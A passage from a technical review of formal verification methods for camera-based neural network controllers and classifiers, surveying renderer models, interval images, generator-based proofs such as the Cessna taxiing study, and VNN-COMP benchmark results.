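*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) improves the bounds instead, by using several line segments per pixel. On handwritten digits rotated by up to 30°, with the range cut into 6° pieces, this method certified 91% of images and Super-DeepG certified 86%. But with 1° pieces, Super-DeepG reached 98% and took 0.40 seconds per image instead of 28.3. Simple bounds on many pieces worked better here. This approach is easy to use with one parameter, but dividing the range of each of the six numbers that describe a camera's position and orientation into 60 would create about 47 billion pieces.

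Rotating a photograph is equivalent to moving the camera only when the camera rolls about its line of sight. When a camera moves sideways, near objects shift farther in the image than distant ones, and a single photograph doesn't record how far away each object is. A proof about camera movement therefore needs the geometry of the scene.

### A camera written as a network

*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) models the whole camera that supplies images to a network landing an aircraft. The scene consists of two lines, the edges of a runway 40 m wide and 3,000 m long. The image has 16 × 16 pixels, and a pixel is 1 if a runway line crosses it and 0 otherwise. The network takes this image as input and outputs how fast the aircraft's nose should pitch up or down.

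Projection divides by distance, which a ReLU network can't do exactly because it computes only piecewise linear functions. Santa Cruz and Shoukry avoid the division by describing the aircraft's position with image coordinates instead of metres and angles. They use the two points where the ends of a runway line appear in the image, (ζ₁, ζ₂) and (ζ₃, ζ₄), and the number ζ₅ = ζ₁ζ₄ − ζ₂ζ₃.

With these as inputs, the rest needs only linear expressions and ReLUs. Let A and B be two neighbouring corners of a pixel. The runway line crosses the edge AB if its ends lie on opposite sides of AB, and A and B lie on opposite sides of the runway line. The signs of four linear expressions in ζ₁ to ζ₅ show which side each point is on. Two numbers a and b have the same sign when |a + b| − |a| − |b| = 0, and |a| is ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). Repeating the test for all four edges takes 68 ReLUs per pixel for each runway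 line. The whole image takes 34,816 ReLUs, while the controller it feeds into has 256. The camera network needs no training because its weights follow from the geometry.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry describe the network's images as identical to the camera's, but they can't be exactly identical. The output of a ReLU network changes continuously, while a black-and-white pixel jumps from 0 to 1. Near the jump, the network must either produce greys that the camera never produces or end in a threshold, which is not a ReLU. The division by distance also remains. A simple range of aircraft positions has a complicated shape in the new coordinates, and the equations of motion have to convert between the old and new coordinates.

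To get from single images to a landing, the researchers divided the new coordinates into 4,096 cubes. From the equations of motion, they worked out how much the controller's output could vary within a cube before the aircraft could reach a specified unsafe state. Their search looked ahead 20 steps of 0.1 seconds each, or two seconds of flight. A verifier then checked the joined network against that limit, taking an average of 76 seconds per cube. At that rate, all 4,096 cubes would take about 86 hours. The paper gives times for 100 random cubes and for the first 500, and concludes that the network is safe. The method is sound but not complete, so a failed check wouldn't have shown that the aircraft was in danger. It also can't represent noise in the image.

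### Guarantees about the camera's pose

Two papers from early 2026 use similar camera models to guarantee a position estimate, but do not analyse what the vehicle does next. Both assume the camera is looking at a flat object of known shape, such as a road sign, and try to recover the camera's pose (its position and orientation).

Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, extend the fixed-weight camera to filled shapes and 640 × 480 images. They use its images to train a second network, which estimates the pose, and test that network on a regular grid of poses. The largest error on the grid is ε. For the poses between grid points, they add a margin, which gives

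error ≤ (δ + η)(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε

Here η is the grid spacing. L₁ limits how fast the image can change as the pose changes, and L₂ limits how fast the estimate can change as the image changes. δ is the greatest distance between two poses that produce the same image, and it limits the accuracy of any estimator, as in CAMUS.

For a slow-vehicle sign, the grid had 1.58 million poses and ε was 375 mm, which gives a bound of 434 mm for position and 21.8° for orientation. For runway markings scaled down to 30 cm by 10 cm and viewed from 1.2 to 4 m away, the bound is 2,033 mm, which is too loose to be much use at that distance. Ordinary geometric methods were far more accurate on typical images of the sign, with median errors as low as 3.7 mm against the network's 57.3 mm. However, the usable geometric methods returned no acceptable answer for 14% to 30% of poses, and some of their answers were off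 by more than 60° in orientation.

Two of the values in the formula are doubtful. Santa Cruz and colleagues set δ to 0 because no two poses on the grid gave the same image, but the grid points are 50 mm apart, and poses much closer together share images. They also set L₁ to 1 without deriving it. No finite value can be correct for a black-and-white camera, because a tiny movement can flip a pixel from 0 to 1. A limit on how many pixels can change within one grid step might work instead, but the paper doesn't supply one. If L₁ were 10, the sign's bound would be 508 mm. The 434 mm figure is better treated as a well-tested estimate than as a proved limit.

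Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, compute the pose geometrically instead of with the neural network. They divide the possible poses into boxes in advance and enclose all the images that each box can produce. Rotation introduces sines and cosines, which they replace with a simple formula and an error bound. For example, for angles between 30° and 90°, sin x is within 0.0602 of 0.4851x + 0.2981, with x in radians. Because the sine and cosine formulas both use the same x, errors can partly cancel later, as in the two-pixel example.

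This gives a small zone for each corner of the object. The program draws the smallest convex outline around all the zones of a shape and marks every pixel inside as possibly lit. When a real image arrives, the program discards each box whose marked area can't account for the lit pixels, then uses the observed corners to narrow down the remaining boxes.

The true pose was in the certified set for all 100 simulated views of a runway and all 138 real images of a road sign. On average, the set filled less than 1% of the possible range in the simulation. With real images it filled 5.5%, or 1.2% after basic noise removal, and the calculation took two to four seconds. The guarantee assumes that the object is clearly visible with nothing else in view, that the camera reliably detects its edges, and that noise affects at most 1% of the pixels. Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff chose the 1% limit after examining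 their own recordings.

This enclosure could also serve as an input set for a neural network, and it allows all six numbers of the pose to vary. But the set would be loose, because the enclosure identifies pixels that may be lit but not pixels that must be. A verifier would therefore have to let every marked pixel be either 0 or 1.

### Regions from which the image stays the same

Objects in an ordinary scene hide one another, which can't happen when the scene contains only a single flat object. Habeeb, Deka and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, considered scenes made of coloured triangles, in which the nearest triangle determines each pixel. They wanted to prove that a drone starting anywhere in a small region reaches its target without hitting anything.

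Their method relies on the fact that a digital image doesn't change at all when the camera moves a very short distance. In their renderer, an image depends only on which pixel each triangle corner falls in. They compare each pixel to a torch at the camera that shines a narrow beam into the scene. The image stays identical as long as every corner stays in the same beam. The set of camera positions where this holds is an image-invariant region.

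These regions have flat sides if the camera always faces the same way. A corner X metres to the right and Z metres ahead falls in pixel column a when

a ≤ fX/Z < a + 1

where f is the focal length in pixels. Multiplying by Z, which is positive, gives aZ ≤ fX < (a + 1)Z. Both X and Z are simple differences between the corner's position and the camera's, so the condition is linear and the division is gone. If the camera could also turn, sines and cosines of its angle would multiply those differences and the sides would curve. Habeeb and colleagues therefore fix its orientation.

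Every position in an invariant region gives the network the same image, so a single run produces an exact result for infinitely many positions without any bounds on the network's layers. The number of regions limits this approach. Each corner that could move from one pixel to the next adds a plane that cuts through the starting region, and 100 planes can cut a cube into as many as 166,751 pieces. AirVerif, the tool built on this idea, proved safety in scenes of around 100 triangles.

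### Interval images

In *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues (2024) gave up exactness to handle larger scenes. For a region of camera positions, their new tool, CamVerif, computes one interval image, which stores a lower and an upper limit for the red, green and blue of each pixel. Every image the camera could take from the region must fit within those limits.

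CamVerif first treats each triangle as alone in the scene. It finds the different images of the triangle that can be seen from the region, which are usually few because a triangle has only three corners. For each pixel, it records the range of colours and the range of depths (distances from the camera). If the triangle covers a pixel in some of these images but not others, the pixel also gets the background colour, at infinite depth. A thousand triangles with four images each require 4,000 small calculations. An exact method would also have to determine which combinations of images, one per triangle, can occur together.

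CamVerif merges the triangles as an ordinary renderer would, but with ranges instead of single values. At each pixel, it finds the smallest upper limit on depth and discards any triangle that is certainly further away, since that triangle can't be visible there. The pixel's colour range must then include the colours of all remaining triangles.

Habeeb and colleagues give the example of a red triangle in front of a green one. At one pixel, the red triangle is always present at a depth of 10 to 10.5 and the green one is never nearer than 20, so the pixel is certainly red. At another pixel, the red triangle appears from some camera positions and not from others, so its depth ranges from 10 to infinity. The green triangle or the white background could then be visible, so the pixel can be red, green or white. Separate limits on each colour channel can't represent only those three colours. All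 three channels end up with the full range from 0 to 255, which also allows blue and black.

The paper proves that the interval image contains every true image. As printed, however, the algorithm gives each covered pixel the colour of the triangle's first corner, while the renderer blends the colours of all three corners. The two agree only if each triangle has a single colour, so the proof also needs that condition.

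### Following a vehicle through the scene

The vehicle repeats a simple cycle. It takes a 49 × 49 image, its network chooses left, straight or right, and it moves at the corresponding velocity for a fixed time before taking the next image. CamVerif follows a whole region of positions through this cycle:

1. It computes the interval image for the region.
2. It asks the verifier α,β-CROWN, for each of the three directions, whether any image within the limits could make the network choose it.
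3. It moves the region in every direction that remains possible, which creates up to three new regions.
4. It checks whether the space swept out by each move touches any triangle in the scene.

If nothing gets in the way before all the regions reach the target, the vehicle is safe. The process has to end because the method requires the vehicle to move forward at each step.

When a sweep touches a triangle, the collision may be spurious, since the interval image contains images that the camera can't take. CamVerif traces the positions that would lead to the collision back to the last point where the network could output more than one direction. It then computes a new interval image for this smaller region, with tighter limits. If the network can no longer output the direction that leads to the collision, the collision was spurious. If it can output only that direction, CamVerif traces the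 positions further back, and if it reaches the start, the collision is real. If more than one direction is still possible, CamVerif cuts the region into small cubes and repeats the test on each. For cubes that remain undecided after several rounds, it falls back on exact invariant regions, so in theory it always reaches the right answer.

In a scene of buildings with 5,187 edges, AirVerif had found only 22 invariant regions for the starting area after more than 9 hours. CamVerif computed the interval image of the same area in 3 minutes and finished the whole proof in 48 minutes. AirVerif did not finish on any of the 11 larger scenes. On small scenes, though, AirVerif's exact method was sometimes much faster. It took 126 seconds on one scene with 39 edges, while CamVerif took more than three hours because it had to split the starting region into 240 pieces to rule out three spurious collisions.

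| Scene | Edges | Regions followed | Directions ruled out | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buildings | 5,187 | 12 | 23 of 36 | 48 minutes |
| Pine tree | 11,091 | 9 | 18 of 27 | 64 minutes |
| Largest warehouse | 50,376 | 218 | 81 of 654 | 36 hours |
| First street-map scene (London) | 68,400 | 403 | 0 of 1,209 | 82 hours |
| Second street-map scene | 95,850 | 397 | 5 of 1,191 | 76 hours |

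The fourth column matters more than the second because it shows how far the proof depended on the network. In the buildings scene, the interval images ruled out nearly two thirds of the possible moves, so the proof depended on what the network does. In the London scene, they ruled out none, and the drone was safe whichever direction it chose at every step. The same proof would therefore hold for a network that chose at random. The result shows that the software can process a scene of that size, but it gives no information about the network. The same is almost true of the largest scene.

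The proofs also start from very small regions. In the buildings scene, the starting region was a cube 1 cm across, and the target was 6.5 m away. In one of the small scenes, every starting position in a 1 cm cube was safe, but a 3 cm cube at the same place included one that led to a collision. Five runs with targets 25.5 m away were still undecided after 20 hours. Habeeb and colleagues expect that CamVerif would prove all five safe given enough time, but they do not estimate how long it would take.

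### Rendering steps that resist bounds

Changes in which surface is visible cause the most trouble. When an edge crosses the centre of a pixel, the pixel jumps from one surface's colour to another's, however slowly the camera moves. The pixel's interval has to include both colours and everything between them. Smaller regions reduce the number of affected pixels, but if a region contains a jump, the interval for that pixel is still as wide as before. The problem grows with the number of edges in view, which is probably why the detailed street scenes did so badly. Streets typically contain railings, leaves and wires, which add many edges.

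Division by depth is easier to handle, though each group's approach has a different drawback. Santa Cruz and Shoukry changed coordinates, which made the aircraft's motion harder to describe. Habeeb and colleagues fixed the camera's orientation, which excludes any vehicle that turns to steer. Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff let the camera turn but accepted an error allowance on every corner. Such bounds get looser as objects come closer, because dividing by a range of depths that almost reaches zero gives a very wide range of positions in the image.

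Each combination of discrete choices needs its own proof, which multiplies the computing time but doesn't weaken the bounds. If each of the 2,366 combinations in the two-car driving scene took as long as the buildings scene, the proofs would take about 79 days on one computer, though they could run in parallel.

These methods have made the least progress on lighting. A matte surface under one fixed lamp is easy to handle because its colour doesn't depend on the camera's position. A moving sun changes the angle θ smoothly, and linear bounds like DeepG's could bound that change. Shadows are harder because they need a second visibility test, from the lamp to the surface, and each shadow edge causes the same jumps as the edge of an object. Light that bounces between surfaces is harder still, because the colour of one point depends on many others, and a verifier would have to bound the average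 over all possible light paths.

CamVerif avoids all of this by giving each triangle corner a fixed colour and omitting light sources. The two pose papers and NNLander-VeriF use black-and-white images. None of them could have represented the aircraft's own shadow, which caused many of TaxiNet's afternoon failures. Widening every pixel's range could allow for the missing lighting, but a range wide enough to cover a hard shadow would bring back the problems of a large pixel ball.

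### Certificates from random camera movements

Randomised smoothing gives a weaker kind of guarantee but needs no bounds on the renderer. The system renders the scene from many positions scattered randomly around the camera's position, runs the network on each image, and returns the most common answer. Hu and colleagues applied this to camera motion in 2022. They also built MetaRoom, an indoor benchmark that includes a dense three-dimensional point map of the room for producing the extra views.

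Suppose the scatter along one axis follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the winning answer with probability at least p, where p is more than one half. The vote then can't change unless the camera moves by at least

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to the matching number of standard deviations. Nobody knows p exactly, so it has to come from samples. If σ is 5 cm and all of 1,000 rendered images give the same answer, then p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence. Φ⁻¹(0.993) is about 2.46, so the certificate covers movements of up to about 12 cm.

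Randomised smoothing only needs to run the renderer, so it works even with a closed game engine that draws shadows and reflected light. But the certificate covers only the vote, so the original network may still fail at a position within the 12 cm. The vote also requires views from positions the real camera does not occupy, so the vehicle needs a three-dimensional map of its surroundings or some other way to produce them. There is also a 0.1% chance that the sample was misleading. Cohen and colleagues do not use randomised smoothing for this last reason, since they want deterministic guarantees for runway detection.

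### Searching for failures with gradients

A differentiable renderer can also help find failures. It computes how each pixel changes when a scene parameter changes slightly. Combined with the network's derivatives, this shows which small change to the scene would lower the correct answer's score most. A search makes that change, renders the scene again, and repeats until the network fails or the score stops falling.

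Visibility also makes gradient-based search difficult. In an ordinary renderer, moving an edge slightly usually changes no pixel, so the derivative is zero and gives the search no direction. Many differentiable renderers therefore blur the edges a little. Because the blur may cause a failure, anyone who finds one this way should render the scene again with the ordinary renderer.

A confirmed failure is a counterexample for that renderer. Finding one can take seconds where a proof takes days, so it makes sense to search first and start the verifier only if the search finds no failure. Finding no failure does not prove the property, because the search follows the gradient of the score and can miss a narrow fault where the score is flat on either side.

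## Proving properties through a learned generator

Programmed renderers are hard to bound because they compute projection, visibility and lighting. A learned generator has no separate steps for these. Like the network under test, it consists of weighted sums and simple nonlinear operations, so an ordinary verifier can often bound it without new mathematics. But its images are not computed from geometry, so a proof covers whatever images the generator learned to produce.

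### Joining the two networks

When the generator is a network, connecting it to the network under test gives one longer network, with the image as an intermediate layer. The combined network takes scene parameters and latent values as input and returns, for example, a steering angle.

For the two-pixel camera, the proof took only one step when the verifier carried linear expressions in s. A joined network lets the verifier carry such expressions through a whole image. CamVerif instead gives the verifier separate limits for each pixel, which loses the relation between pixels.

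A ReLU generator is also continuous, so splitting the range of s into small enough pieces tightens the bounds on every pixel, even where an edge moves.

Learned generators can also be small. NNLander-VeriF needs 34,816 ReLUs to draw two lines exactly on a 16 × 16 image, or 136 per pixel. The runway generator in the next example only approximates the view, so it can use just 1,024 ReLUs for an 8 × 16 image, or 8 per pixel.

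### A proof about taxiing

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, applied this idea to an aircraft that steers by camera. A Cessna 208B taxis at 5 m/s with a camera on its right wing. An existing network takes an 8 × 16 greyscale image and estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline, in metres, and its heading error θ, in degrees. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle:

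φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

The researchers wanted to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway and that it moves towards the centre.

They collected 10,000 images along one 200 m stretch of runway in the flight simulator X-Plane 11, at random positions up to 11 m from the centreline and random headings up to 30° either way. They cropped each image, converted it to greyscale, reduced it to 8 × 16 pixels and shifted its average brightness to 0.5. They trained a conditional GAN whose generator takes p, θ and two latent values between −1 and 1. The latent values were meant to capture what changes as the aircraft moves along the runway, mainly how much of a centreline dash is in view.

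The GAN used convolutional layers, which suit images, but most verifiers at the time required a plain network of fully connected layers with ReLUs. The team therefore used distillation, which means training a smaller network to imitate a larger one. The smaller generator has four hidden layers of 256 units. Its training minimised the average of

‖G_conv(z, s) − G_plain(z, s)‖₁ − λ·D(G_plain(z, s), s)

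where s is the state (p, θ), z holds the latent values, and D is the score that the GAN's other network gives an image for looking real. With λ at 0.007, the new generator mostly learned to copy the old one, with a small reward for realism.

They also tried training the plain generator directly against D, without the images to copy. This led to mode collapse, a common failure in which a GAN produces only a few kinds of image. The generator seemed to draw only the gaps between the centreline dashes. A proof with this generator would have covered a runway with no centreline paint, and nothing in the verifier's output would have shown this.

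With the copied generator joined to the control network, the proof had four steps:

1. Divide the range of positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 cm by 0.47°.
2. For each cell, compute the smallest and largest steering angle over every state in the cell and every allowed latent value. The verifier used branch and bound to find these limits to within 0.0001.
3. From the steering range, compute every cell that the aircraft could enter next.
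4. Follow these transitions through the grid.

Step 3 uses two equations of motion:

p ← p + vΔt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

Here v is the speed, Δt is the time step and L is the distance between the front and back wheels, which is 5 m. At a heading error of 10°, the aircraft drifts sideways by about 0.87 m each second. Steering at 5° turns it by about 5° each second.

The edges of the runway are 10 m from the centreline, so every cell beyond that counts as a failure. The program marks these cells, then keeps marking any cell that could lead to a marked one until it finds no more. Every unmarked cell is safe. This showed that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error stays on it. The cells on the runway that the program couldn't prove safe were near the edges with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably can't turn in time.

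For the other property, the program started from every position on the runway with a heading error below 10° and computed where the aircraft could be after each step. This region shrank towards the centre and stopped changing after 16 seconds, so the aircraft remains in it from then on.

Strictly, the guarantee for "all later times" applies to an endless runway that always looks like this 200 m stretch. At 5 m/s the aircraft crosses the stretch in 40 seconds, and the generator has no images of what comes after.

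### What the taxiing proof leaves out

The generator learned from a simulator, so its errors add to the simulator's. A real photograph may differ from the X-Plane image of the same scene, and the X-Plane image may differ from anything the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues measured only the second difference. They already had a programmed renderer in X-Plane, but no verifier could bound its output, so they used a GAN as a simplified copy of a small part of X-Plane that a verifier could analyze.

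That part is narrow, and Katz and colleagues leave other weather and other times of day to future work. A generator trained on images from one short stretch in one set of conditions is unlikely to produce the dim light, aircraft shadow or runway crossing that had caused errors in TaxiNet.

Katz and colleagues also changed the input set after seeing their first verification results. The generator often drew images with visible flaws when its latent values were near −1 or 1, so they cut the range to between −0.8 and 0.8, which keeps 64% of the original square of latent values. Excluding images that no camera could take is reasonable, but the excluded 36% may also have contained realistic images that the network handled badly. They report that the cut did not make their measure of coverage much worse.

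They call this measure recall. For each training image, a verifier finds the closest image that the generator can produce, by Euclidean distance in pixel values. The recall at a distance r is the fraction of training images that have a generated image within r. The copied generator had higher recall than the one with mode collapse, so the measure can detect mode collapse. In the copied generator's worst match, the angle of the runway's edge line was slightly shifted, while the other generator's worst match lacked large parts of a centreline dash.

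But the generator learned from these same images, so the measure is little guide to how well it would match new ones, even from the same simulator. The proof also doesn't cover the gap between a real image and its closest generated image. A distance of 1 can mean that one pixel has changed from black to white, or that all 128 pixels have changed by 0.088, about 23 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Either change could alter the control network's output, and step 2 doesn't allow for that.

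One could close this gap by adding pixel noise of size up to r to every generated image and repeating the proof. That would increase the number of inputs from 4 to 132, and Katz and colleagues leave it to future work. It would take less computation to find a bound K on how many degrees the steering angle can change per unit of image distance, then widen every steering range by K·r in both directions. If K were 2 and r were 1, the extra 2° of steering would have the same effect as misjudging the position by 2.7 m, so the guarantee would probably become much weaker.

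The proof is stricter than necessary because it allows any latent values at each step. A dash may therefore appear or vanish from one image to the next in ways it would not on a real runway.

### Lines through latent space

Classifiers have no steering rule or equations of motion, so the property to verify is usually that the answer stays the same while something in the image changes. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, describe such changes as lines in latent space. They encode a photograph of a face and its mirror image, then join the two encodings with a straight line. Decoding the points along the line gives a head that turns from one side to the other. A classifier that detects baldness should give the same answer throughout.

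Ordinary linear bounds work badly here because they describe a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its members. If the set contains both end images, it must also contain their pixel-by-pixel average, which shows two faces superimposed. Avoiding such images would require cutting the latent line into many short pieces.

*Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021) describes a verifier called GenProve, named ApproxLine in the 2020 version, that follows the line itself through the network. A weighted sum keeps the line straight, but a ReLU bends it wherever the ReLU's input crosses zero, so GenProve cuts it there into straight pieces. Following every piece gives an exact result, but the number of pieces can grow very quickly, so GenProve replaces groups of short neighbouring pieces with boxes and keeps the long pieces exact.

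It also records how much of the original line each piece or box represents. In a small example from the 2020 paper, a line has become six pieces. The program puts five of them, which represent 60% of the line, into one box. If the network gives the right answer for the whole box, then it is right on at least 60% of the line, whatever happens on the sixth piece. Adding up the shares of all the boxes and pieces where the network might be right gives an upper limit on how much of the line it gets right.

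For 64 × 64 portraits, the decoder and classifier together had almost 100,000 neurons. On 100 pairs of portraits, the average gap between the lower and upper bounds was less than 0.002, and the computation took under 30 seconds. Exact tracking often ran out of memory, and random sampling often failed to produce equally tight bounds within a minute.

For one turning head, 32 of the classifier's 40 answers provably stayed correct along the whole line. For a face given a moustache, 30 of the 40 answers stayed the same along the whole line, and the answer to "no beard" stayed the same on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the line.

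These percentages are precise measures of shares of a line in one generator's latent space, not of the chance that the classifier is right about a person with a moustache. Another generator might spread the early stages of the moustache over more of the line and so give different percentages. GCert, from Yuan and colleagues, also certifies along latent directions, but it is designed to use directions that change one thing at a time. A line also has only one varying quantity, whereas the taxiing proof has to cover every combination of four.

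### Taking the decoder out of the proof

In 2023, Hanspal and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, found a way to verify latent sets without bounding the decoder. (LVM stands for latent variable model, a family that includes VAEs and GANs.)

One method splits the classifier in two. The early layers turn an image into a list of features, and the final layers turn the features into an answer. After the early layers, the method adds an encoding layer that turns features into latent values and can be run backwards exactly. A region of these latent values defines the input set. The verifier runs the encoding layer backwards to get the matching features and then checks the final layers. The decoder is needed only for training and for turning counterexamples into pictures.

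Hanspal and Lomuscio compared this with the usual method of placing a decoder in front of the whole classifier. Each row below covers 100 queries, on 64 × 64 images, about whether a classifier's gender prediction stays the same as a head turns. FID is a standard measure of how much the overall statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, and lower is better.

| Method | ReLUs or similar units in the proof | FID | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided | Mean time per proof |
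| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiny decoder in front | 5,000 | 219 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 s |
| Deeper decoder in front | 27,000 | 107 | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 s |
| ResNet18 decoder in front | 200,000 | 90 | 0 | 42 | 58 | – |
| Encoding layer, 32 latent values | 64 | 114 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 s |
| Encoding layer, 392 latent values | 1,300 | 102 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 s |

In the first three rows, the verifier could prove nothing through the decoder that produced the most realistic images, which is a serious problem for the usual method. The same happened with 128 × 128 images.

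The last two rows show many more proofs, but these proofs establish a different property because they leave out the early layers. If the early layers turn an unusual photograph into misleading features, its latent values may fall outside the region, and the proof doesn't apply to it. The higher number of proofs therefore doesn't show that the classifier is more reliable than the other method suggested. Hanspal and Lomuscio address the concern that the network helps to define its own input set. They argue that the early layers and the encoding layer together are just another encoder, and measure how close the encodings of partly turned objects come to the line.

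One advantage of their definition is that the set contains all images whose latent values fall in the region, including photographs that no decoder could reproduce. In principle, a system could compute the latent values of each new photograph and check whether the proof applies to it. This is of little use when the region is a line, because almost no photograph has latent values exactly on it. When the region was a small box around an image's latent values, they could extend it no further than 0.01 in each direction with 32 latent values, and even then they proved fewer than 10% of the queries.

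Counterexamples are less reliable too. The verifier finds latent values that give a wrong answer, but the decoder may turn them into an image that the classifier gets right. Only 34% of the counterexamples for faces were still misclassified after decoding, compared with 85% for traffic signs. A short gradient search starting from each failed counterexample raised these figures to 100% for faces and 92% for traffic signs.

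### Errors that build up over time

The taxiing proof repeats its calculation at every step, so small overestimates accumulate. Cai, Fan and Bak identified two causes in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems* (2025).

Within a step, the original method computes a steering range for each cell and then combines the extremes of that range with the extremes of the cell. If the heading error in a cell runs from 5° to 5.5°, the network probably steers back harder at 5.5°, but the method also combines 5.5° with the weakest correction found anywhere in the cell. Between steps, it rounds the result up to whole cells, which adds positions the aircraft can't reach.

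Cai and colleagues reduced the error within a step by including the equations of motion in the analysis, so that each heading stayed paired with its own correction. They first added the equations to the network as an extra layer, but this failed because α,β-CROWN's early bounds on the steering angle were so wide that the tangent in the equation was unbounded. They then used an exact method that tracks how each output depends on the inputs, and approximated the motion with linear formulas and an error allowance. To reduce rounding, they joined two steps into one network with two copies of the generator and controller, and rounded only at the end.

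| Method | Cells reachable from one cell after two steps | Cells in the final region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original method | 55 | 661 |
| Motion included | 40 | 383 |
| Motion included, two steps joined | 25 | 240 |

In this rerun, the original method converged after 22 seconds of taxiing instead of 16, and a 2024 paper on the same aircraft reports 20. All three figures can be valid, because each is an upper limit that depends on details of the approximation.

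Cai and colleagues also studied a car that must brake before it hits a stopped vehicle. The generator draws the view at a given distance and outputs 3,072 values, 24 times as many as the runway generator. They divided the combinations of distance up to 60 m and speed up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. Simulations produced collisions from 3,463 of them. With a convolutional controller that updates 20 times a second, the one-step method proved none of the other cells safe, even for a car almost stationary 60 m away.

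Rounding explains this result. A car in the slowest row of cells moves at most 0.3 m/s, or 1.5 cm per update, but each cell is 60 cm long, so rounding up lets the car reach the next cell in a single update. In the calculation, it therefore hits the vehicle after about a hundred updates, or five seconds. Joining two steps proved 384 cells safe, while joining three proved 2,669 safe and left 3,868 undecided. Joining more than three made the network too large to analyse in a practical time.

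Lowering the controller's update rate helped more. Only 7.4% of cells remained undecided at 10 updates a second, and 3.5% at 5. But the car performed slightly worse, so an engineer who chose a controller only by its proportion of proved cells would pick the worse one.

The method also worked on a version with 22 convolutional layers and two attention layers, leaving 7.8% of cells undecided at 10 updates a second. But the four latent values could vary only between −0.01 and 0.01. If the generator was trained on values between −1 and 1, as in the taxiing study, this range covers one hundred-millionth of the latent space. The proof covers a wide range of distances and speeds but hardly any variation in how the scene looks.

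In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) instead analysed the taxiing controller as if it updated continuously. For each cell, they fitted a linear formula for the steering angle and added an error band around it. They then used a standard tool for analysing differential equations to track the aircraft's motion without separate control steps.

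| Updates per second | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | Continuous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cells verified as staying on the runway | 90% | 89% | 76% | 0% | 84% |

The 84% is a guarantee only if the network's steering always stays within the error band. When ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues tried to prove this, two leading verifiers could neither prove nor disprove it for about 80% of the cells, in some cases even after 12 hours. A few of the other cells had counterexamples about 5% outside the band. Widening all the bands by 10% reduced the verified share only from 84% to 83%, but most bands remained unproved.

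Verifiers have since become better at answering such queries. The same group submitted 60 of them to the yearly competition, and Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that six of the seven programs settled them all, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to the other. However, 60 queries are a small fraction of the number needed for 16,384 cells.

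### The competition's generator benchmark

The competition also includes cGAN (conditional GAN), a benchmark proposed by Cai, ArjomandBigdeli and Bak. A generator takes a distance and four latent values and produces an image of a car at that distance. The image then goes to the GAN's discriminator, which learned to tell real images from generated ones and also estimates the car's distance. The verifier must determine whether that estimate stays close to the requested distance as all five inputs vary over small ranges. The images are 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels, and the networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters. Some contain a vision transformer, an image network built around attention layers.

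| Program in 2025 | Proved | Counterexample | Settled, of 21 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| NeuralSAT | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| PyRAT | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| SobolBox | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| nnenum | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| NNV | 5 | 11 | 16 |

SobolBox searches by sampling, so its nine "proved" results are not proofs, although they agree with the other programs' totals.

The leading programs therefore solve this benchmark well, including networks far larger than the one in the taxiing proof. However, their proofs are quite limited because the generator and the discriminator were trained together on the same images. The distances they use could match each other even when a person looking at the picture would judge the distance wrong. The benchmark tests whether verifiers can handle joined networks, but it can't show that the generator draws cars in the right place.

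In another benchmark, based on work by Wu and colleagues, a digit classifier takes its input from a generator that distorts handwritten digits. Kaulen and colleagues report that three programs settled all 72 queries, with 65 proofs and 7 counterexamples.

### Diffusion and video models

Diffusion models produce much more realistic images than these GANs, which makes them a natural choice of generator. A diffusion model is also a neural network, and joining it to a classifier is just as easy to write down, but computing useful bounds for the combined network is difficult.

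Size is part of the problem. Large text-to-image models commonly have a billion parameters or more, compared with at most 68 million in the cGAN benchmark. They also have far more inputs. Even the compressed starting noise described earlier has 16,384 values, and halving each value's range once would make 2^16,384 pieces. One could fix the noise and vary only a few quantities, such as the distance to a car, but the resulting small input set would contain only scenes generated from that one noise pattern.

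Attention layers make the bounds looser. An attention layer computes a weighted average over different parts of an image, and the weights also depend on the image. It multiplies varying quantities together, applies an exponential function, and divides so that the weights add up to 1. Suppose there are two parts, each with a score between −1 and 1. Each weight then lies between about 0.12 and 0.88. If both parts have the value 1, the average is always 1. But a verifier that bounds the weights separately gets a range from about 0.24 to 1.76, because separate bounds don't capture that the weights add up to 1. This is the two-pixel problem again, and it can occur in every attention layer.

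Better methods preserve some of these relations, as the transformer results from Cai and colleagues show. Still, the competition's transformer benchmark uses networks with only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, kept small so that verifiers might succeed. In the 2026 results from Ladner and colleagues, many of its queries were answered by only one program. The benchmark leaves out queries that simple bounds can settle, so it makes transformers look somewhat harder to verify than they are on average.

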